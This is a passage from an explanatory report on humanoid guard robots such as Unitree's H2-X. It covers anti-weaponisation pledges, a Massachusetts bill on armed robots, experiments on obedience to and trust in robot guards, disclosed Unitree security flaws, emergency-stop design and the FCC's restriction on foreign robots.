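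The companies wanted robots to benefit people, and a robot that saves a woman's life plainly does, so stopping a man with a knife isn't the misuse they described. A bodyguard that only stepped in an attacker's way would be easy to defend under their letter. A robot that any buyer could send to beat someone up would comply with the letter's wording but defeat its purpose. Unitree hasn't explained which kind of robot the H2-X is supposed to be, or which functions a buyer could switch on.

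In the letter, the makers promised to review customers' intended uses where possible, to avoid weaponisation. Unitree could apply this to robot guards by asking each buyer where the robot will work and whether it will touch people. It could also leave the fighting moves out of the version sold as a guard.

### Unitree and armed robot dogs

Since signing the letter, Unitree has continued to call itself a civilian robot company, and it asks H2 owners not to make dangerous modifications. Both statements are consistent with the pledge, but they leave most of the responsibility with buyers, who can ignore a request on a product page.

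Armed robot dogs have kept appearing. A December update to Michigan Tech's page on the letter describes a Chinese company that mounted a machine gun on a four-legged robot and had a drone drop it off. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed robot dogs with rifles on their backs during a military exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought the robots looked like Unitree models.

The resemblance doesn't show that Unitree broke its promise, because a buyer can get a robot from a dealer and bolt a rifle to it without telling the manufacturer. Unitree would have broken its promise if it had supplied the robots knowing what they were for, or had helped to fit the guns. Its description of itself as a civilian company doesn't show whether it did either. Sales records and the robots' serial numbers could, but outsiders usually can't see them.

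Robot dogs also show a practical weakness in any promise not to arm general-purpose robots. A robot that can carry a 10 kg camera over rubble can also carry a 10 kg gun. The manufacturer can refuse to sell a gun mount, but preventing the robot from carrying that much weight would also make it less useful.

### Bills against armed robots

Some of the companies behind the letter have also asked for laws. Boston Dynamics supported a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, as did the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a Boston Dynamics lawyer and two industry representatives testified for one version of the bill in July 2025. The company has a commercial reason to want such a law, since armed robots could scare off its customers and a law would also bind competitors that did not sign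 the letter.

The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed its version by 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's announcement, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) covers robots that follow commands, react to sensor data or do both, so a company couldn't escape the law by arguing that its robot had acted without a command.

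The bill creates two main crimes. The first is to make, sell, own or operate a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon", meaning any device designed to threaten, incapacitate, injure or kill a person. The second is to use any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them.

The table applies this to a private robot guard facing an intruder. No court has interpreted the text, so the middle cases are readings of it.

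| What the robot does | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|
| Films the intruder and calls the police | Allowed |
| Blocks the only way out | Possibly a crime, as restraint |
| Holds his arms until the police arrive | A crime, with up to 2½ years in jail for a first offence |
| Kicks him to the ground | Not named in the bill |
| Carries a baton or pepper spray | A crime, with at least 18 months in prison or jail |

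Oddly, a robot's owner could go to jail under this bill if the robot gently holds someone, but perhaps not if it kicks him. A prosecutor could argue that the kick falls under the first prohibition because a leg designed for fighting is a weapon. The words "equipped or mounted" make this difficult, since people don't normally say a robot is equipped with a weapon because it has legs. If the robot kicked the man to keep him on the floor, the prosecutor could more easily call it attempted restraint.

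The gap matters less when someone deliberately sends a robot to kick a person. Unless they were lawfully defending somebody, they can already be charged with assault, so the bill would add little. A specific rule on striking would be more useful where a robot kicked someone without being instructed to and prosecutors couldn't prove that its owner had intended it.

Police would get exceptions, but narrower ones than the press coverage suggests. Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats. In the text, the second exception covers only "the destruction of property" when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Police could blow open a door to reach a gunman, but a repeat of Dallas would seem to fall outside the exception because it doesn't mention using explosives against a person. The exceptions also concern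 armed robots, so they don't clearly allow a police humanoid to hold a suspect with its hands.

As of June, the bill was before a Senate committee, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an article by the law firm Mintz. The formal session was due to end on 31 July. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in the EFF article *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans across the country were realising that no laws protected them from armed police robots. This suggests that the bill hadn't become law, but the evidence is weak because he was writing about the police and overlooked San Francisco's ban.

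Other states have also focused on attached weapons. California's legislature unanimously passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned robots equipped with weapons. It had no exception for the police, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would block useful police work. A New York proposal would stop civilians from arming robots, and one in Montana would also apply to the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A ban on attached weapons might not apply to an H2-X that punched someone.

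EFF's own proposal would come closer. It wants cities to buy no armed robots and argues that multi-purpose robots "should be restricted from causing harm", which would cover a fist as well as a gun. That restriction would also cover a robot that broke a child's wrist while pulling them away from a car, so lawmakers would have to write an exception for rescues and decide how much harm to allow.

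## Experiments on how people treat robot guards

Under a rule like EFF's, a robot could still try to obstruct an attacker as long as it hurt nobody. McClurg (2025) tested this idea in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, in which 150 men from a university played a gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the scene of a 1999 massacre. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the knife scene in Unitree's video, although its robots had wheels and never touched anyone.

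### Getting in a gunman's way

Each man had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled students and teachers as he could, while one robot on each floor tried to interfere. Some robots drove to where their software predicted he would be five seconds later. Others followed him from five metres away. Some also had flashing lights and a siren, and some added a puff of smoke every second.

| What the robots did | Average number of victims |
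|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Got in his way | 32.1 |
| Got in his way with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
| Followed him with lights, a siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Got in his way with lights, a siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 47%, while robots that only got in the gunman's way reduced it by 9%. With 30 men in each group and widely varying scores, a gap of three victims could easily be due to chance. Robots that kept their distance but released smoke did better than robots that blocked the gunman without releasing smoke.

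Smoke therefore seems to account for most of the effect. McClurg didn't test smoke without a robot, so a smoke machine on the ceiling might have worked just as well. The experiment also didn't measure whether smoke would slow down people trying to escape.

The simulation made the robots' job easier than it would be in a real school. The robots always received the gunman's location from cameras, so they never had to identify him, and their sensors made no errors. The robots could also move 30% faster than he walked. McClurg describes the group without robots as part of an earlier study, so those men may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

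The weak effect of blocking is discouraging for using robots as bodyguards. It fits the earlier calculation that an attacker can get around a robot standing in an open space by walking only 16 cm further.

### Who wants robots that use force

The most recent evidence from China comes from *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,194 police officers in a northern provincial capital in May 2025. The officers watched two 30-second simulated videos. In one, a friendly humanoid comforted a girl who couldn't find her parents. In the other, a humanoid met a suspicious person in a dark alley, used facial recognition and gathered intelligence.

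After each video, the officers answered seven questions about their support for the robot, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The "crime-fighting" robot averaged about 4.6 per question and the service robot about 4.5, so the officers supported both about equally. Officers who said they knew more about AI were more supportive.

The tasks in the alley were surveillance and investigation, so this doesn't show that the officers wanted a robot to hit anyone. The researchers sent the invitation through internal police chat groups and couldn't calculate a response rate, so officers who were keen on robots may have been more likely to answer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of people in China supported AI, compared with 39% in Australia, but people who support AI in general may not want a robot that can tackle them in a shopping centre.

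The evidence on robots that act against a person is older and comes from online participants. In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot checking badges at a secure entrance. The robot let two men in and refused a third, who looked confused, came closer and tried to scan his badge again. After a final warning, the robot dazzled him with a strobe light, and he covered his eyes and backed away.

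The viewers found the robot fairly competent but uncaring. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated its ability at 4.3 and its benevolence at 2.6, while women rated them at 4.7 and 3.1. Women also trusted it slightly more than men did, but everyone in the video was male and the robot had a male voice, which may have affected men and women differently.

The researchers then asked where people would like to use such a robot, with 1 meaning strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

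| Place | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Home | 2.0 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.2 |
| Crowd control at a public event | 2.4 |
| Hospital | 2.4 |
| College campus | 2.6 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.7 |
| Police station | 2.9 |
| Government building | 3.1 |
| Military installation | 3.5 |

Home ranked last, although some Weibo users had hoped a humanoid would guard their house. But these viewers had just watched a robot use a strobe light to dazzle a man who may only have misunderstood it. No comparison group saw a human guard do the same thing, or saw the robot stop an obvious intruder, so the low ratings could reflect a dislike of robot guards, of strobe lights or of this particular decision. The study is also more than seven years old, and people have since seen many robots that are more capable.

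### What the robot is said to be for

Unitree says the H2-X is meant to "serve and guard", and experiments suggest that such descriptions can affect how trustworthy people think a robot is. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a checkpoint video in eight versions. The versions differed in how reliable the robot was and what intentions it was said to have. Reliability affected how much people trusted the robot, and both factors affected how trustworthy they thought it was.

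*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports a follow-up with 340 people, who trusted a robot described as benevolent more than one described as protecting itself. It suggests that a robot's intentions may matter most when it can decide for itself how to act. A manufacturer could gain trust by promising that its robot will take damage rather than hurt someone. But the people in the experiment had only the description to judge by, and a manufacturer can write the same description for a robot that doesn't behave that way.

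Purpose also changes opinions about weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. Because the researchers changed both purpose and effectiveness, the figures can't show which mattered more.

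Experiments like this may also overstate approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study from February 2026, notes that these experiments mostly involve Americans and often use "terrorist" targets. Unitree's knife scene has the same weakness because the man is plainly dangerous. A fairer question would also mention the harmless visitors a robot might mistake for attackers, such as the 36 a year in the earlier lobby example.

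None of these results shows whom people would blame for an injury. Gallimore and colleagues deliberately made it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault, but they reported trust rather than blame. Someone might distrust the robot and still blame the visitor for ignoring its warning, or the company that deployed it.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same scene with a human guard, a teleoperated robot and an autonomous robot. Each viewer would divide 100 points of blame among the visitor, the guard or robot, its operator, its owner and its manufacturer. If the owner's share rose when no person was in control, public opinion would roughly match the likely legal position in China. If the robot's share rose instead, companies might avoid criticism more easily by using autonomous guards.

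### Obeying a robot at the door

A guard who only observes and reports still has to give instructions. *Robot authority and human obedience* (Agrawal and Williams, 2017) tested whether people would follow a robot guard's instructions in a public building in Sydney. The robot, a PR2, had two arms and a wheeled base that stayed still during the experiment. It stood in front of an exit on two Sundays and told people to use another one 30 metres away.

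In the milder version, the robot spoke and held a sign that read "The exit is Closed," and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. In the more aggressive version, it had no sign but spread its arms and raised its body when someone kept approaching, and 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed. People rated the second version as more aggressive, at 2.35 out of 5 compared with 1.73 for the first.

The threatening gestures clearly didn't produce a large increase in obedience, but the experiment can't show that they reduced it. The sign may have persuaded people in the milder version. If both versions worked equally well, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Nobody tested the sign without the robot, and a sign on a chair might have turned away just as many people.

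The experiment is also weak evidence that a human shape helps, though McClurg cites it as showing that people more often obey a robot guard that seems human-like. In the aggressive version, people who obeyed rated the PR2's human-likeness at 2.74 out of 5, and those who disobeyed rated it at 2.55. That difference means very little because only 43 people answered.

In another experiment, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed a person in a lab coat, while 46% obeyed Nao, a small humanoid robot. Geiskkovitch and colleagues also found, in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, that about half of people continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They did not detect an effect of the robot's body, though a larger experiment might.

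Height may matter more than having a head and two legs. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes an earlier study of telepresence robots, which carry a remote person's face or voice. Participants felt more dominant, and the robot's operator had less authority, when the robot was shorter than they were. But another study found that people felt safer and more comfortable with shorter robots. An H2's height of 182 cm may therefore give it some authority but also make visitors uneasy.

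In all of these experiments, people gave up little by obeying the robot. A visitor in Sydney lost less than a minute by walking to the other door. A burglar who obeys a robot gives up what he came for, so he has a much stronger reason to test whether it can stop him.

### Trusting the wrong robot

People who obey robots too readily create a different security problem. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs warned residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator steered the robot while it asked passers-by to open the door. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company. The experiment covered 72 encounters with 108 people.

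| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, without a disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise raised the robot's success with individuals from 19% to 76%. Several people who met the undisguised robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the disguised one believed it was delivering cookies. A criminal could use the same trick with a robot dressed as a guard, and real robot guards would make the disguise more believable.

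Groups helped the undisguised robot far more often than individuals did. Their members may have felt reassured by one another or enjoyed the novelty. In one group, somebody asked the robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in. According to Harvard's engineering school, Booth was troubled that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised.

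People who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb usually helped it anyway. They did so in 13 of 15 encounters, compared with 29 of the other 57. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. According to one passage, the researchers asked people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations", but asked those who had refused why they hadn't let the robot in. The first question prompts someone to mention a bomb more directly than the second.

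It is also unclear whether people trust robots more than human strangers, because no human stranger asked to enter the dormitories in the Harvard experiment. Booth and colleagues mention an American government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

People can also keep trusting a robot after it makes mistakes. Booth and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot, including those it had earlier led along obviously roundabout routes. Several said that the robot's lit sign, "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", had made it seem legitimate. A robot guard would have a similar effect during a fire, which would help people escape if it led them to an exit but put them in danger if it took a wrong route.

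### What a video can't test

None of the participants in these experiments faced a 70 kg humanoid walking towards them. Gallimore's participants watched a screen, those playing gunmen in McClurg's experiment wore headsets, and the Harvard robot was small enough for one student to kick. The Sydney researchers programmed the PR2 to stop moving its arms when anyone came close.

People's attitudes to robots may change after they meet one. In *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, Park, Van de Zande and colleagues note that media and staged demonstrations often shape what people think of robots. They studied people who tried out a four-legged robot themselves. A fair test of a humanoid guard would let people walk past it, argue with it and see it make a mistake before asking whether they wanted it in their building.

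Researchers could study how people treat robot guards without letting the robot hit anyone. A trained actor in protective clothing could play the intruder while volunteers watched from behind a barrier. The researchers could then ask the volunteers how close they would stand to the robot next time, and measure how close they actually went.

### Do robot guards deter anyone?

In the most direct test of deterrence, researchers left out a plate of food marked "reserved" and compared what happened when nobody, a person or a robot was watching it. People behaved more honestly when a person was watching. The robot attracted more attention, but people took as much food as they did when nobody was watching, according to ZME Science (2016). Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, suggested that even people who thought the robot could see them probably didn't expect it to object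 or report them.

His explanation suggests a cheap way to improve robot guards. A robot that greets people, looks at them and says a supervisor is watching may deter more theft than a silent one, without using force. A uniform might also help, since the cookie box worked so well at Harvard.

An experiment on cheating was more encouraging. People cheated when they were alone or with a robot that only gave instructions, but the researchers couldn't prove any cheating when the robot acted as a watchman. Some people may still have cheated undetected, and a professional thief may behave very differently from someone tempted to cheat in a laboratory.

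The patrol trials add little evidence, because cities introduced other measures at the same time or had no comparable place without a robot. Chen and colleagues also note that people in New York repeatedly vandalised the K5 and hardly used its emergency button.

A good field experiment would take place in shops, where theft is common enough to measure. Each shop would try five conditions in random order: no change, a prominent camera, a wheeled robot, a humanoid and a human guard. The number of months needed for each condition is roughly

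n = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

where a is the usual number of thefts per month and b is the number with the robot. The factor 7.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If a shop normally has 20 thefts a month and a robot prevents a quarter of them, each condition needs about 11 shop-months. Eleven shops could test all five conditions in five months. A car park with two break-ins a month would need 110 months per condition to detect the same percentage reduction. The short trial in Times Square was therefore very unlikely to produce a convincing result for a rare crime. Real thefts also come in clusters, so each of these tests would need more months of data.

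The researchers should count missing stock rather than thefts that the robot records, because a robot with four cameras may notice thefts that staff used to miss. They should also check nearby shops, in case the thieves move there. One month per condition might be too short for regular visitors to discover what the robot can't do, so it would be better to leave each robot in place for six months and compare the first month with the last.

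The same experiment could test whether the humanoid's apparent strength matters. Half of the shops with a humanoid would put up a sign saying it never touches anyone, and the other half would not. If thefts were equally rare in both groups, being watched would be enough to deter thieves, and a shop would have no reason to pay for a robot that can fight.

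## Security flaws found in Unitree robots

A robot guarding a shop is no use if a thief can take control of it. In September 2025, outside researchers published two sets of findings about Unitree's robots. One described a flaw that could give a stranger full control of several models, and the other described data that a G1 sent to outside servers without its owner's knowledge.

### The wireless set-up flaw

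On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use the flaw to take over the robot completely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An infected robot could then infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

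The article lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) add the R1, another humanoid, in *Cybersecurity AI*.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but that could be enough for a burglar. A robot isn't watching the door while it restarts, and a standing humanoid may fall over if its balancing program stops.

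Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the two made the flaws public, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them to users soon. In the passage IEEE Spectrum quotes, the company doesn't say which flaws it had fixed.

Makris had also helped find a hidden remote-access service in an older robot dog, the Go1. He told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that he couldn't say whether Unitree had built it for surveillance or programmed carelessly. In a statement reprinted by TechBullion, Unitree replied that the service was only for demonstrating remote control to customers and that it did not collect user data without permission.

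The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two more flaws in the G1 EDU, disclosed on 27 August. One could give someone within Bluetooth range full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. In July, Unitree had fixed an ownership check so that the owner of one G1 could no longer reach other people's robots. But The Hacker News found no guidance from Unitree confirming which software version fixed either flaw.

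None of these reports names the H2 or H2-X as affected. A May report by the security company Recorded Future (2026) lists the same five models for the wireless flaw. The H2's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe, because Unitree launched it a month after the disclosure and the list draws on the original research. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, all Unitree models use software derived from the same code. The H2 may have inherited the flaw, or Unitree may have removed it before the launch. A buyer would need an independent test of the H2-X to find out.

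### Data sent from a G1

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a study for the robot security company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) spent ten minutes recording what a Unitree G1 sent over the internet. The robot reported its battery level, joint positions, orientation and running programs every five minutes. The owner was not asked for consent and had no setting to turn the reports off.

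In the study's summary, Mayoral-Vilches also lists sound and images among the data sent, but the measurements don't support this. In ten minutes the robot sent about 215 kilobytes to two servers. That is enough for 1.7 seconds of video at one megabit per second, a modest rate, or less than two minutes of speech at 16 kilobits per second, a low rate. In their shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that the robot sent sound or video. It might do so at other times, since it has software for streaming video to the cloud.

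The study also gives a sending rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server. At that rate, ten minutes of data would total about 77 megabytes, roughly 400 times what the researchers recorded. The rate may therefore describe short bursts rather than a continuous stream.

Despite these problems, Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a "Grade B", and in the shorter paper the researchers call it the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, a buyer who chooses another brand may get a less secure robot. Alias Robotics develops AI security software and argues in both papers that robots need such software, so it benefits when customers worry about robot security.

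*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by the Czech Technical University's CIIRC institute, cautions that the public evidence about the G1's data comes mainly from these two papers. Nobody has yet repeated the tests on a large scale across different software versions.

### Why a guard is a bigger target than a performer

A hacked guard robot would be dangerous for longer than a hacked stage robot, which performs for only a few minutes, usually with an operator close by. A guard robot may stand among visitors all day or work alone in a warehouse all night. It is close to the people and goods it protects, and an H2 is strong enough to injure someone. A hacker could also use its cameras and microphones to learn who comes and goes, what staff say at the front desk and which doors they leave unlocked.

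Even ordinary status reports could help a burglar. CIIRC notes that movement data collected over a long time can reveal routines and the layout of a building. If a robot reports its battery level every five minutes, someone with access to a few nights of these reports could work out when it leaves its post to charge.

A flaw that spreads between robots also makes a second robot less useful as a backup. If two robots each break down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But an attacker who can infect one through the other can disable both at once. Bribing one human guard, by contrast, doesn't corrupt another. An attacker can also take control of a robot guard without its owner noticing, although the TMTPost columnist wrote that a robot guard can't desert.

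Makris told IEEE Spectrum that Nottinghamshire Police in England were testing a Go2, one of the affected models, and that the force had ignored his attempts to warn it before he published the flaw.

CIIRC recommends putting the robot on a separate network, allowing only approved connections, and recording who gave it which command. The record would also help a court decide whether an operator, an owner or a hacker had made a robot hit someone. Keeping the robot offline gives the best protection against data leaks, but a guard robot couldn't then call the police. A single monitored connection to a control room is probably the best compromise.

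### Who may switch off a guard

A burglar facing a robot guard has a reason to misuse its emergency stop, unlike most spectators at a kung fu show. The robot can't be left to decide who may press the button, because if it mistook a harmless visitor for an intruder, it would also refuse to let that visitor stop it.

In the earlier lobby example, a robot intervened against 36 harmless visitors and one real attacker a year. If everyone it confronted pressed the button, 36 of the 37 presses would be justified. This is a reason to let anyone use the button, though someone could die as a result of the one unjustified press if the robot was shielding a victim.

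The main options have different weaknesses. This comparison rests on reasoning about how each would work, not on tests with robot guards.

| Safeguard | Can a bystander use it? | Can an attacker defeat or misuse it? | Does it work on a hacked robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot that cuts the power | Yes | Yes, by pressing it | Yes, if it is wired directly to the motors' supply |
| Button that makes the robot kneel | Yes | Yes, by pressing it | Not reliably |
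| Remote stop for an authenticated supervisor | Only by calling for help | Yes, by blocking the signal | Only if it bypasses the robot's main computer |
| Arms too weak to injure | No action needed | Yes, by overpowering the robot | Yes, if the limit is mechanical |

An authenticated remote stop accepts a command only from someone who can prove their identity, for example with a cryptographic key, which keeps a burglar from sending a false command. But if the supervisor takes three seconds to notice a mistake and react, a robot walking at one metre per second will travel three metres in that time, and a robot already holding someone could injure them.

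The makers must also decide what the robot does when the connection fails. If it stops, an attacker can disable it by jamming the radio, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it remotely. A robot that only watches can let go of anything it is holding, stand still and keep recording while the control room treats the lost signal as an alarm, but a robot bodyguard in the middle of a fight has no equally safe option.

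A hacker with full control could make the robot ignore a command to kneel, which is another reason to give it a second button that cuts the power.

Limits on strength have the same weakness if they exist only in software. A mechanical limit is safer, such as a clutch in the shoulder that slips above a set torque. With a limit of 30 newton-metres and a straight arm 0.6 metres long, the robot could press with at most

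F = τ ÷ L = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 newtons,

which is below the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained pressure on an adult's face. If the robot bent its arm so that the hand was 0.3 metres from the shoulder, the force would double to 100 newtons. The clutch also wouldn't make a fast punch harmless, because the arm is already moving when it lands.

Engineers can't weaken the legs in the same way. When a 70 kg robot stands on one bent leg with the knee 20 cm out of line, the knee has to withstand about 137 newton-metres of torque. A leg that strong can also push a person hard, and a kick adds the energy of the swing.

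These measures work together fairly well for a guard that only observes and reports. Anyone could press a button to make the robot kneel, but the button would also alert the control room and keep the cameras running, so a burglar who pressed it would reveal his presence. A supervisor could restart the robot after a prank, and trained staff could use a separate control to cut the power if the robot didn't respond to the button.

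This arrangement doesn't work for a robot that physically protects people, because an attacker who needs only five seconds to reach his victim can ignore the alarm. Hiding or locking the button would protect the victim, but someone the robot mistook for an attacker would then have no way to stop it. Unitree would have to solve this problem before the H2-X could do in a real lobby what it does in the knife scene.

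### The American restriction on foreign robots

The United States responded to worries about hacked robots with a broad trade restriction. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The category includes mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. The FCC (2026) explains that the law required the listing after a group of government agencies convened by the White House judged the robots a threat.

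The agencies' two reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy if supplies failed, and that hackers could use the robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". According to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, the measure is preventive and doesn't cite a confirmed attack campaign against robots in use.

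Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models on the list can't get it. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, owners may keep using their robots, and federal agencies may still buy new ones. The Department of War can exempt products it considers safe. Vacuum Wars' *FCC grants first conditional approvals* (2026) reports that Husqvarna products have received such exemptions.

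The listing could have made existing robots less secure. According to a later FCC notice (2026), it would also have blocked changes to robots already on the market, so the commission issued a waiver. Similar FCC waivers for foreign drones and routers let makers keep sending out protective software updates until at least 1 January 2029.

*China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree warned investors it might not be able to sell future models in the United States. The G1, H2 and R1 already had authorisation. Unitree presented the H2-X almost three months after the restriction began, so it would probably need an exemption unless the FCC accepted it as a version of the H2. The American market provided 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in its latest reported period, down from 19.5% in the previous one.

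China's commerce ministry called the restriction discriminatory, although it applies to robots from every foreign country. Ma cites a Reuters report, based on four sources, that many non-Chinese suppliers are likely to receive exemptions, which supports the ministry's complaint.

In Demaitre (2026), *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, the robotics adviser Georg Stieler says that American start-ups and researchers could lose access to cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He adds that years of restrictions on Chinese drones haven't produced a competitive American maker of consumer drones.

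The FCC ban's definition is also very broad. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, it covers ground robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that can sense their surroundings and have a fairly modest network connection. Many robot vacuum cleaners fit that description.

Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, strongly supports the measure and says foreign-subsidised robots must not dominate the American market. His company stands to gain from the measure. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that the findings about Unitree convinced him that cybersecurity is a major issue. He thinks the government restricted more than one company because Beijing has authority over all companies operating in China.

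Little's argument is a reason to distrust Chinese suppliers in general, but where a robot is made doesn't show how secure it is. A robot built in Ohio could have the same Bluetooth flaw and still get authorisation. An American security company can also still buy a G1, with whatever flaws remain in it, while a new Unitree model with better security would need the Department of War's approval.
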